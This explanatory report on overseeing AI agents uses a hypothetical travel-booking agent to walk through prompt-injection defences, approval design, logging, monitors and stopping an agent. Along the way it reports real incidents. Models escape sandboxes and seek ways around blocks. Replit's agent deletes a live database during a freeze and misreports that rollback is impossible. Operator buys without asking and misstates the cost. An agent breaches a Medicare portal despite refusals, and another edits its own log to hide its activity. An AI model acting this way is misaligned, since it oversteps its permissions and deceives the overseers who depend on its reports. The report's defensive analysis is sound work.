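How often a model tries to bypass its limits therefore still matters. Anthropic gave several models more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because Mythos 5.2's outputs mentioned a suspected test more often than those of earlier models.

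In its internal use of Opus 5, Anthropic saw attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's outputs. If the booking agent behaved the same way, it could still make up to ten such attempts in its 100,000 monthly steps.

### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

The defences so far assume that planted text may change what the agent decides to do next. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, prevents this by settling the plan before the agent reads any untrusted content. For the Lisbon trip, it would work roughly as follows:

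1. A planning model sees only the employee's request and the list of tools. It writes a short program that finds Thursday's meeting, extracts its time and place, searches for flights, selects one, pays, and sends the reference to the employee.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email, a second model reads the email and returns only that fact. This model can't call any tools.
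4. The interpreter records where each value came from and checks it against the company's policies before every tool call. A policy might state, for example, that text from a client's email may not go to an outside address.

An instruction in the client's email to forward messages has no effect on the plan, because the planning model never reads it and the program contains no forwarding step. This protection doesn't depend on whether the model recognises the attack.

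Planted text can still supply a false fact, such as the wrong airport. It can also influence which of the planned alternatives the program follows, although it can't add a new one. If the plan says to take the train when no flight arrives in time, a false flight timetable could put the employee on a train. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents, calls this branch steering.

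ROPE, another design covered in *Evolution Under Fire*, guards against some false facts by accepting sensitive values only if they come from a trusted source. The booking agent could then take a payee's details only from the company's list of approved sellers, never from an email.

CaMeL completes far fewer tasks when its policies are switched on. In tests for *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), it completed 18 of 48 tasks (37.5%) with policies on, with each of two models. Randori, the paper's own design, also tracks where data comes from but completed about twice as many. CaMeL without its policies completed roughly as many as Randori, so most of the loss seems to come from the restrictions on data, not from fixing the plan in advance. Such restrictions block some tasks. For example, an agent can't read a bill from an untrusted file and pay it unless a person or a rule first declares the file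 trustworthy.

TypeGuard, a similar system, also completed fewer tasks once it enforced its policies, dropping from 15 of 21 to 8 on a set of workplace messaging tasks. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports that its system, TACIT, completes about as many tasks as CaMeL without a separate planner. The only attack counted as successful against TACIT was in the travel tests, where the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that recommended another. TACIT's rules allow this because the user may read public reviews, but a planted review can also mislead a person.

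Fixed plans are also hard to write for work with many surprises. At step 12 of the Lisbon booking, the agent found an eight o'clock appointment and asked the employee about it. A fixed plan would have needed a branch for this. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a whole computer. The adapted plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 tool calls and 4 branches for the original design on simpler tasks. Each extra branch is another choice that planted text could influence.

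### Rules on sequences of actions

The booking agent may need to open a client file to learn where a meeting is, and it needs to send email to deliver a booking reference. Each action is harmless alone, but reading the file and then emailing an outsider could leak the file's contents. Ordinary permissions can't block only that sequence, because they don't take into account what the agent did earlier.

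Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose rules that do. Before each action, a program outside the agent calculates

π(A, P, s, Σ)

where A is the agent, P is the list of steps it has taken so far, s is the action it proposes, and Σ is a shared record of what all the company's agents have accessed. The result is a number from 0 to 1, the probability that the action would break the rule. An ordinary permission is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action. An instruction in the prompt doesn't fit the formula at all, because it makes a bad sequence less likely but can't stop one.

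A rule for the booking agent could read: "Once the agent has opened any mail, calendar entry or client file during a task, it may send information only to the employee who made the request. The one exception is that it may send the listed booking details to approved travel sites." A proposed action scores 1 if it breaks this rule and 0 if it doesn't.

| Proposed action after reading the client's email | Score | Decision |
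|---|---|---|
| Search an approved site by airport, date and number of passengers | 0 | Allow |
| Ask the employee about her eight o'clock appointment | 0 | Allow |
| Enter her name and date of birth, taken from the staff record, on an approved site | 0 | Allow |
| Send the booking reference to the client | 1 | Block |
| Open a web address that appeared in the email | 1 | Block |

The fourth row shows a drawback of the rule. The employee may want her client to know when she is arriving, but the agent can't tell him, so she has to forward the reference herself. If the agent keeps notes between tasks, the restriction also has to apply whenever it reads notes that contain private information. Otherwise the agent could read a file in one task and send its contents in the next.

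Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores of several rules into the probability that an action breaks at least one of them:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

Ten rules that each give a score of 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, so a company that keeps adding cautious rules may block actions that no single rule would have blocked. The formula also treats the scores as real, independent probabilities. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that current systems use them as rough measures of severity, because nobody has enough labelled records to calibrate them. The booking agent's yes-or-no rule avoids this problem.

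A rule like this works only if every action passes through the program that checks it. An agent that writes and runs its own code can pack several actions into what looks like one step. If an agent delegates part of the work, its record also has to include what the other agent read. Kaptein and colleagues present no experiments, so the effect on leaks and completed bookings is still unknown. Two of them work for Kyvvu, a company that makes such a checking program.

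### What tight limits cost

If the booking agent completed only 37.5% of its tasks, as CaMeL did with its policies on, staff would have to make 3,125 of the 5,000 monthly bookings themselves, and the company would lose 46,875 of the 75,000 euros a month that the agent saves. The limits could still be worth it if they prevent leaks, because one 500,000-euro leak every two months, the rate assumed earlier, costs an average of 250,000 euros a month.

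The people who use the agent see this trade differently because they notice the thousands of bookings that fail every month but not the leaks that were prevented. An employee whose trip the agent refuses to book will probably ask for an exception. If exceptions take a week, she may give the agent her own password, which removes most of the protection. After enough complaints, an administrator may give the agent access to the whole web rather than add the one hotel site that was missing from the list.

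Developers face similar pressure. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Claude Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are as robust as before. Those filters target dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests rather than prompt injection, but the result shows that a developer can sometimes reduce unnecessary blocks by making a filter more precise without weakening it.

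Agents can also try to get around a limit. OpenAI tested its models in work settings where an error message or policy notice blocked them. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the block in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off its other safeguards. Still, a limit that blocks legitimate work gives an agent more occasions to look for a way around it.

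Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new rule in a flag-only mode, which records what the rule would have blocked without blocking it. The travel company could apply the sequence rule to last year's requests and find, for example, that most of the messages the rule would have blocked were itineraries for clients. It could then allow a fixed itinerary form, sent only to addresses in its client register, and keep every other outside message blocked.

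## Deciding when a person must approve

Fixed limits don't stop every mistake, such as booking a ticket for the wrong Thursday. An employee who knows about the trip could catch it before the payment. But people have little time for checking and become less attentive the more they check, so the deployer has to choose which decisions to ask them to approve.

### Five ways to involve a person

| Form | Advantage | Weakness | What the person must be able to judge |
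|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | Can stop any mistake before it takes effect | Takes the most time | Every tool call, however technical |
| Approve the plan | One decision covers the whole task | A plan can't cover every surprise | Whether the approach suits the goal |
| Approve certain acts | Saves attention for the acts that matter | Somebody has to choose the right acts | The consequences of those acts |
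| Watch and interrupt | The agent doesn't wait for answers | A payment can go through before anyone reacts | Whether the agent is going wrong, as it happens |
| Review afterwards | The reviewer can check a sample at any time | Too late for acts that nobody can undo | Whether the result is right and how to repair it |

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners set limits in advance, follow the agent as it works, or review the result. How closely they check depends on risk, the importance of the task, trust and time pressure. Time pressure is a poor reason to check less, because a mistake such as a wrong ticket does as much harm when people are busy.

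Anthropic originally had Claude Code, its coding agent, ask before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says this was workable because most users are programmers who can read the commands. Cowork, a similar product for office staff, has a fixed boundary instead, since Anthropic doesn't expect Cowork's users to judge technical commands. The employee travelling to Lisbon knows whether she can move her eight o'clock appointment, but she probably can't tell whether opening an unfamiliar web address would leak her mail. The agent should therefore ask her about dates and ask the company's IT staff about new websites.

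Claude Code also has a Plan Mode, which lets the user edit and approve the whole plan before the agent starts. NIST sees such "flight plans" as a way to reduce the number of approval requests. A plan for the Lisbon trip might be to arrive before two on Thursday, return that evening, and stay within the travel policy. The employee could approve this in seconds, but the agent would still have to ask about her eight o'clock appointment.

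### How approvals wear out

Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic reports that they paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. By August 2026 they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

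Independent evidence supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions went through automatically, in some cases because the user had turned off approval requests to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, including some of the 80, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. Because the paper covers only reported problems, it can't show how often user review prevents them.

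Even before AI agents existed, people tended to accept permission requests without paying much attention to them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, in which few users paid attention to or understood the permission screens that appear when they install software. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people accept consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. More encouragingly, Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design.

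Attackers can exploit this habit. NIST compares it to attacks that flood people with login requests until they approve one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to tire reviewers or to show them harmless-looking summaries. Such summaries would exploit automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's proposals without checking them.

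Limiting what an agent can reach reduces how often it has to ask for approval. When Anthropic added a sandbox that let Claude Code write in its project folder but blocked the network by default, permission requests fell by 84%. A sandbox helps less with payments, which have to reach systems outside it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by stepping in when something goes wrong. The data don't show whether they step in soon enough. Interrupting works better for code, which a programmer can often restore, than for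 a payment that goes through in a second.

### What a high acceptance rate proves

A reviewer who approves 97% of requests may be doing the job well, if 97% of the requests deserve approval. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests and a reviewer who never reads them would approve 100%, so their approval rates would barely differ. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users were more tired or that the agent had improved. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read them, although plans may also need changes more often than single commands do.

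Showing people a bad request tests whether they check what they approve. Anthropic ran this test with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

An automatic approver, a separate AI model that checks each action, blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. The approver does less well outside this test. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and warns that the approver can't replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

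The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic published the result to support making the automatic approver its default, so an independent replication would be valuable. The study shows that people can approve nearly everything without checking, but it doesn't measure how often an employee would catch a mistake when looking at her own travel dates.

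### Which acts are worth a person's time

The booking agent saves staff time worth 60 euros an hour. Approvals use up some of that time:

| What a person approves | Requests a month | Time per request | Hours a month | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 100,000 | 15 seconds | 417 | 25,000 euros |
| Every payment | 5,000 | 1 minute | 83 | 5,000 euros |
| Expensive, non-refundable bookings only (a tenth) | 500 | 1 minute | 8 | 500 euros |

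Approving every step would cost a third of the 75,000 euros the agent saves, not counting the time people lose when a request interrupts their work.

A request is worth making if the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger than the cost of the check:

p × c × L > k

Here p is the chance that the act is wrong, c is the chance that the person notices, L is the loss that remains after someone has undone whatever can be undone, and k is the cost of the check. L is smaller when more of the act can be reversed. If the company can cancel a ticket for free within 24 hours, and someone looks at it in that time, L is close to zero.

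At 99.9% success per step, about 2% of bookings are faulty. This example assumes that every ticket is non-refundable and costs the average 400 euros, and that a one-minute check costs 1 euro. If employees notice 17% of faults, checking all 5,000 payments prevents 17 of the 100 faulty bookings, which saves 6,800 euros for 5,000 euros of staff time. If they notice only 5%, the same checks save 2,000 euros. Employees may do much better than Anthropic's testers, since a wrong date is easier to spot than a dangerous command. But each extra request can lower the catch rate for all the others, so it may cost more than the 1 euro of staff time.

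Checking only the expensive tenth is a safer choice. If those 500 tickets cost 1,000 euros each, a 17% catch rate saves 1,700 euros for 500 euros of staff time. The same reasoning gives a rough rule for other acts:

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake costs little | Let the agent act and review a sample | Let the agent act within a cap and tell the person at once |
| A mistake costs a lot | Let the agent act, but have a person check before the time for cancelling runs out | Ask first, or forbid the act |

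Forbidding an action is better than requiring approval when even an attentive person couldn't judge the request. Under OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), Operator, a browser agent, had to ask before it made purchases, sent emails or deleted calendar events, but could not trade stocks at all.

Under this rule, agents may rarely need to request approval. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by its business customers' agents were irreversible. This estimate is rough because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic could see only individual calls. The booking agent would need approval more often than most, since one in 20 of its steps is a payment.

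### How an agent should ask

The information that a person needs in order to judge an act is often missing from the act itself. "Pay 400 euros to this airline" doesn't show that the ticket is for the wrong Thursday. A better request for the Lisbon trip would include the following:

| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
| The exact act | Buy one ticket from this airline for 400 euros with the company card |
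| Facts to compare | The date and time in the client's invitation, next to those on the ticket |
| Side effects | The eight o'clock appointment has to move |
| Reversibility | No refund after payment |
| Possible answers | Approve, change, refuse this ticket, or refuse all flights this early |

*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that approval requests show an action's consequences and whether it can be reversed, and let users say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. Amazon's Bedrock Agents already offers two kinds of request, one for simple approval and one that returns control so that a person can change the details. Requests should also be worded neutrally, as in the experiment for *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where they describe the action without recommending approval.

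The harness should copy the dates in the approval request directly from the invitation and the airline's page. If the agent writes the request and has misread the invitation, both dates will match and both will be wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites Wang's 2026 work on "approval laundering", which shows that the software can carry out a different act from the one a person approved. The payment service should therefore accept only the exact payment the employee approved. NIST adds that an agent's request for help can become a way to collect passwords, so the agent should never ask for one.

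An agent also has to stop at points that nobody listed in advance. The booking agent should stop when only the employee knows the answer, when two sources disagree about the date, or when its limits block an action. Anthropic found that only 11% of such pauses in Claude Code were to ask for approval, while 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague request. Claude Code also returns to manual approval after the automatic approver has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in one session.

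General encouragement doesn't count as approval. Most of the misses Anthropic examined in its automatic approver came from treating it as if it did. The approver detected the danger but took a loose instruction, such as "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), as permission to overwrite the project's history. An employee who writes "get me to Lisbon whatever it takes" hasn't approved a 620-euro fare. If she doesn't answer the agent's question, it shouldn't buy anything.

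### Operator and the eggs

In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He had logged in to grocery services that had his credit card saved. In a column reprinted by the NZ Herald, he says he walked away from his computer and learned from a credit card alert that Operator had bought eggs. It had paid 13.19 dollars for them on Instacart, although it had found a dozen for 5.99 on a site with a minimum order. Delivery, fees and a tip brought the total to 31.43 dollars, but Operator reported 19.68. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* also gives the total as 31.43.

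OpenAI said that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. In tests OpenAI had published two weeks earlier, Operator made 13 errors in 100 typical tasks when run without safeguards. Five of those errors were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that confirmation requests cut the risk by about 90%. On 607 test tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it.

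If the booking agent requested approval before 92% of its payments, it would still make 400 payments a month without requesting it. GPT-6 Astra, which is much newer than Operator, also made some unauthorised transactions in tests. A payment service that refuses any charge without a recorded approval doesn't rely on the model to request one.

Operator also had a watch mode for sensitive sites such as email, which paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page. If watch mode had applied to Instacart, Operator would probably have stopped when Fowler walked away.

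### Regulating the interface

Lawmakers could require companies to build such controls. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and identified six interface features that a law could require:

- a visible record of the agent's reasoning, plans and actions
- controls for interrupting the agent or taking over
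- a watch mode for sensitive sites
- rules that users can set themselves, including when the agent must ask
- a memory that users can inspect and edit
- a display that shows whether a sandbox is in use and still working

Laws already regulate interfaces. Several countries require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails, and US and EU law requires software that people with disabilities can use. A rule about the interface also affects the system behind it, because a developer can't offer a working stop button without building a way to stop the agent.

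Feng and colleagues recommend starting with features that companies have little commercial reason to add. Many developers already show an agent's reasoning, for example, but few show whether its sandbox is still intact. They also suggest that AI safety institutes and independent evaluators test whether the required features work.

A law can require a feature, but it can't make people use it attentively. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that people in watch mode may become complacent, much as drivers can keep their hands on the wheel of a self-driving Tesla without watching the road. The reasoning an agent displays may not match how it reached its decision. Feng and colleagues also want tests for unintended effects on users. Such tests matter here because people could start accepting a standard approval dialog out of habit if every product used the same one. Their study describes existing interfaces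 and doesn't measure whether any of the six features prevents harm. Interface rules would also have little effect on agents that run in the background with no user present.

### Widening autonomy in stages

Anthropic argues that people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This shows that staff could intervene less while getting better results, but not how much further they could safely go. A deployer can answer that for its own task by setting the conditions for each stage in advance:

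| Stage | Who approves payments | Condition for the next stage | Condition for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent suggests | The employee makes the payment herself | In 3,000 trial payments with no real money, the system asks every time | – |
| 2. The agent pays after approval | The employee approves each payment | At most 27 of 1,000 proposed bookings are faulty | One payment goes through without approval |
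| 3. The agent makes routine payments | The employee approves only expensive, non-refundable tickets | 1,500 such tickets in a row without a fault | Nine or more faults in a monthly sample of 200 bookings |
| 4. The agent makes all payments | Nobody; staff review a sample afterwards | – | One faulty expensive ticket |

The first condition tests whether the agent can get around the approval system, and meeting it supports the claim that this happens less than 0.1% of the time. The second gives 95% confidence that fewer than 3.75% of bookings are faulty, which is the break-even rate without any approvals. The third comes from the rule for when an approval request is worthwhile. If employees notice half of all faults, checking a 1,000-euro ticket isn't worth the cost when fewer than 0.2% of bookings are faulty. Showing that the fault rate is this low takes 1,500 faultless bookings, or three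 months' worth. At a 2% fault rate, the agent would almost certainly stay at the third stage.

The limit of nine faults in 200 allows for chance variation. An agent with a 2% fault rate would exceed it in about one month in 50. If the fault rate rose to 6%, the agent would usually exceed the limit within a month or two.

None of these conditions uses the share of requests that employees approve, because that share would also rise if employees stopped reading them. The company should count faulty bookings from refunds, complaints and its own checks. It can check whether employees are paying attention by occasionally inserting a request with a wrong date, which the payment service would refuse even if the employee approved it. If the company changes the model or the harness, its earlier counts no longer apply, and it should return to the second stage until the new version has met the same condition.

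## Recording, watching, stopping and undoing what the agent does

An agent that makes routine payments without asking can buy the wrong ticket before anyone notices. The company can still limit the damage if it has monitoring that catches the mistake in time, a way to stop the agent, and a record that shows what went wrong. It should set up all three before the agent makes its first payment, because it can't go back and log actions that weren't recorded when they happened.

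### What a log must hold

A useful log lets an outsider, such as a card issuer or a court, reconstruct an act without relying on the agent's own account of it. For the payment at step 17 of the Lisbon booking, the entry could look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who acted, and for whom? | The booking agent, with the versions of its model and harness, for the employee who made the request |
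| Under which mandate? | The head of travel's mandate, the number of the payment token, and any approval the employee gave |
| On what input? | Copies of the invitation, the travel policy and the airline's page as they stood when the agent read them |
| With which tool? | The payment service, with the exact request it received, including the flight and date |
| To what effect? | A charge of 400 euros and the airline's booking reference |

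If the ticket is for the wrong Thursday, the log can show who made the mistake. If the log's copy of the invitation has the wrong date, the client made the mistake. If the invitation is right but the request to the payment service has the wrong date, the agent misread the invitation. If both are right, the airline issued the wrong ticket. The log needs copies because a link to the airline's page would show only the current version, which may have changed since the booking.

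Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) call such a record "decision–action lineage" in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. An auditor can follow it from the source data through retrieval, inference and decision to the action and its effect, and each handover between agents has its own entry. If the booking agent passes the flight search to another firm's agent, the log should therefore show what the booking agent asked for and what the other agent returned.

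A log can't establish why the model chose a step, even if it includes the reasoning that the agent displayed.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident, an agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless after someone challenged its code. An agent that can change its own log could disguise its actions in the same way, and so could an attacker who had taken control of the agent. The payment service, mail server and harness should therefore write the log entries and store them where the agent has no permission to edit or delete them.

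The company itself might also want to alter the log after an expensive mistake. A hash chain makes this detectable. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text, and any change to the text produces a different code. Each log entry gets a hash calculated from its own content and the hash before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

In a hash-chained log, changing entry 500 changes its hash and every later one. If the company sends the latest hash to its auditor each evening, it can't later rewrite that day's entries without creating a mismatch with the auditor's copy. The chain doesn't show whether an entry was true or whether an act went unrecorded. Comparing the log with the card statement and the airline's records helps find false and missing entries.

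### What logging costs in privacy

The copies that make the log useful include messages from clients who never agreed to have them recorded. The log also shows the staff's movements, and anyone who steals it gets everything at once.

The company can reduce the risk by splitting the log in two. One part lists the acts, amounts and mandates, and the company keeps it for years. The other holds encrypted copies of emails and pages, and opening it takes two people and a stated reason. The company can make an old email unreadable by destroying its key, which leaves the hash chain intact.

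Deleting the content early protects privacy but limits later investigations. OpenAI found one of the incidents described below by searching records of past runs, up to 54 days after it happened. If it had deleted those records after 30 days, the search could have missed the incident.

### Monitors and false alarms

A monitor is a program or person that reviews an agent's actions and raises an alarm. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of faulty bookings and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. If 100 of the 5,000 monthly bookings are faulty, it raises 80 true alarms and 98 false ones (2% of 4,900). If only five are faulty, it raises four true alarms and about 100 false ones.

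The share of alarms that are real is

c × b / (c × b + f × (1 − b))

where b is the share of bookings that are faulty, c the share of faults the monitor catches, and f the share of good bookings it flags. The last row below uses the earlier assumption that one booking in 10,000 reveals a confidential trip.

| Failures a month | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
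| 100 faulty bookings | 80 | 98 | 45% |
| 5 faulty bookings | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| 0.5 leaks | 0.4 | 100 | 0.4% |

The monitor is equally accurate in all three rows, but a smaller share of its alarms are true as failures become rarer. With five faulty bookings a month, it would have to flag fewer than one good booking in 1,000 for true alarms to outnumber false ones.

A monitor can be worth running even if most of its alarms are false. At ten minutes per alarm, checking 100 false alarms a month costs about 1,000 euros. If leaks cost 500,000 euros each, or 250,000 a month on average, a monitor that stopped 80% of them would save 200,000 a month. However, reviewers who find nothing in 249 out of 250 alarms will probably not look closely at the real one. Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands that came late in a session, even though they had checked far fewer harmless items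 than these reviewers would.

Even with perfect reviewers, one leak in five would get through. These leaks would cost an average of 50,000 euros a month, more than the agent's net savings of 35,000 euros at 99.9% success per step. For rare and severe failures, then, the company should first remove the agent's ability to cause them, for example by blocking messages to outside addresses, and use a monitor as a backup.

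A second monitor that checks only the flagged bookings would reduce the false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, 100 false alarms would fall to two, but the two monitors together would catch only 64% of the faults. Two monitors built on the same model are unlikely to make independent mistakes, and text planted to mislead one may also mislead the other.

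The company also has to test whether its monitor catches 80% of faults. Five real faults a month are too few to tell, so it has to insert faulty bookings of its own. If it inserts 20 and the monitor catches 16, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

To prevent harm, a monitor must also check the agent's actions before they take effect. An overnight check of the email log, for example, can only report a leak after the mail server has sent the message.

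### Stopping the agent

The employee should be able to stop her own booking, and the agent's owner and the security staff should be able to stop all bookings. The company also needs an automatic stop, because the owner may be asleep when something goes wrong. If the agent works about 160 hours a month, it makes around 30 payments an hour. The payment service could refuse further charges after 60 in an hour, which would cap spending at 24,000 euros an hour. A needless stop delays about 30 bookings for each hour the agent stays off. The company can therefore let many people stop the agent and only the owner restart it.

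Stopping the agent at the wrong moment can itself cause an error. If someone stops it after it has paid at step 17 but before it has read the confirmation at step 18, the company owns a ticket that the employee doesn't know about. When the agent restarts, it may try to buy another. The authorisation server blocks a second ticket for the same request, but only if the harness keeps the same request number after a restart. Someone also needs a list of unfinished bookings so they can complete or cancel each one by hand.

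A company can stop an agent by cancelling its credentials and tokens, so that the mail server and payment service refuse its requests whatever the model does next. This works immediately only if those services check whether a token has been cancelled, which is another reason to use tokens that expire in minutes. Sending the agent a message telling it to stop is simpler but less reliable. The model may not follow the message, which it receives only after any action already under way, and other agents doing part of the work may not receive it at all.

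Cancelling credentials doesn't stop an agent that isn't using any. In the Medicare incident described below, the agent got into a government server without an account or password. To stop it, an operator would have had to cut its network connection or shut down the machine it was running on. Freezing the machine is better than wiping it, because investigators will want the files.

### Undoing what it did

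A snapshot is a saved copy of files or a database that the company can restore. Snapshots suit internal data, but restoring one discards every change made since the copy. Restoring yesterday's calendar to remove a wrong entry would also delete the appointments staff have added today. Snapshots should be stored where the agent cannot access them, or it can delete them along with the original.

A holding period delays an act so that someone can cancel it before it takes effect. A compensating action is a new act, such as a refund or a correction, that offsets an earlier one. It leaves both acts on the record and may not restore the original situation.

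| | Before it takes effect | Afterwards | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable fare | Hold the payment | Cancel and claim 400 euros back | A replacement may cost more |
| Non-refundable fare | Hold the payment | Change the ticket for a fee, if the airline allows it | Up to 400 euros lost |
| Email to a stranger | Hold the message for ten minutes | Ask the recipient to delete it | The recipient may have read or copied it |

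Holding every payment may cost more than it saves, because fares rise and seats sell out. Suppose a half-hour delay raises the average fare by 1%, or 4 euros, which adds 20,000 euros a month over 5,000 bookings. With the 80% monitor, the delay could prevent up to 32,000 euros in losses if 100 bookings are faulty, but only 1,600 if five are. The company would do better to hold only the bookings that the monitor flags. A holding period for outgoing mail is easier to justify, because sending an itinerary ten minutes late does almost no harm and nobody can retrieve it once it is sent.

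Chan and colleagues point out that even when a decision can be reversed, people still need to work out when to reverse it. An employee may want to keep a ticket the agent bought by mistake, and an airline needs to know how long a sale can still be reversed.

### The Replit deletion, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to his posts at the time, he had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the live database. The database held records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent told him a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and recovered the data.

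Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate the development database from the live one. He also said the company was working on a test environment and on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

The agent could disregard the freeze because it was a text instruction, but an agent with no access to the live database can't delete it. These changes were all to the environment and the harness, and the data was recovered because Replit kept backups. The case supports the claim that infrastructure limits damage, although no recovery would have been needed if the model had respected the freeze. It also shows why the people in charge of recovery should check the backups themselves. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer, he might have treated the data as lost.

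### The Medicare portal, June 2026

OpenAI was testing an experimental model, which lacked the full safeguards of its public products, on research questions about public statistics. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that one question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The agent was supposed to answer from published figures.

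Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent found a way to run commands on the server through its public interface, and retrieved public and non-public files. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent found a way around blocks that had been telling it "no".

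OpenAI discovered the breach only when it reviewed billions of past runs after its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. Its security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's public inbox for security tips. Staff saw the email about a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

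| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Breach to discovery by OpenAI | At most 54 days |
| Discovery to OpenAI's email | At least 29 days |
| Email to the prime minister's office | 9 days |

OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

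OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent opened anyone's medical records, and the government described the direct effects as minor. The early accounts were unreliable in other respects. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but in its statement at the end of September it listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles first described the agents' contact with three other government websites as entirely normal, but according to OpenAI's statement, agents found an exposed access key at one of them, the Victorian health department, and used it to query a reporting system.

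The portal's operator had missed the intrusion as well. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why government systems failed to detect it. Two years earlier, national auditors had rated Services Australia's handling of cyber incidents "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024).

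### The Australian review

On 10 November 2026, the government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident and accepted all of them. It did not publish the review's findings, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes Marles as saying the report shows Australia has "really good cybersecurity protections in place". Without the report, outsiders can't check how this claim fits with the agency's failure to notice the breach.

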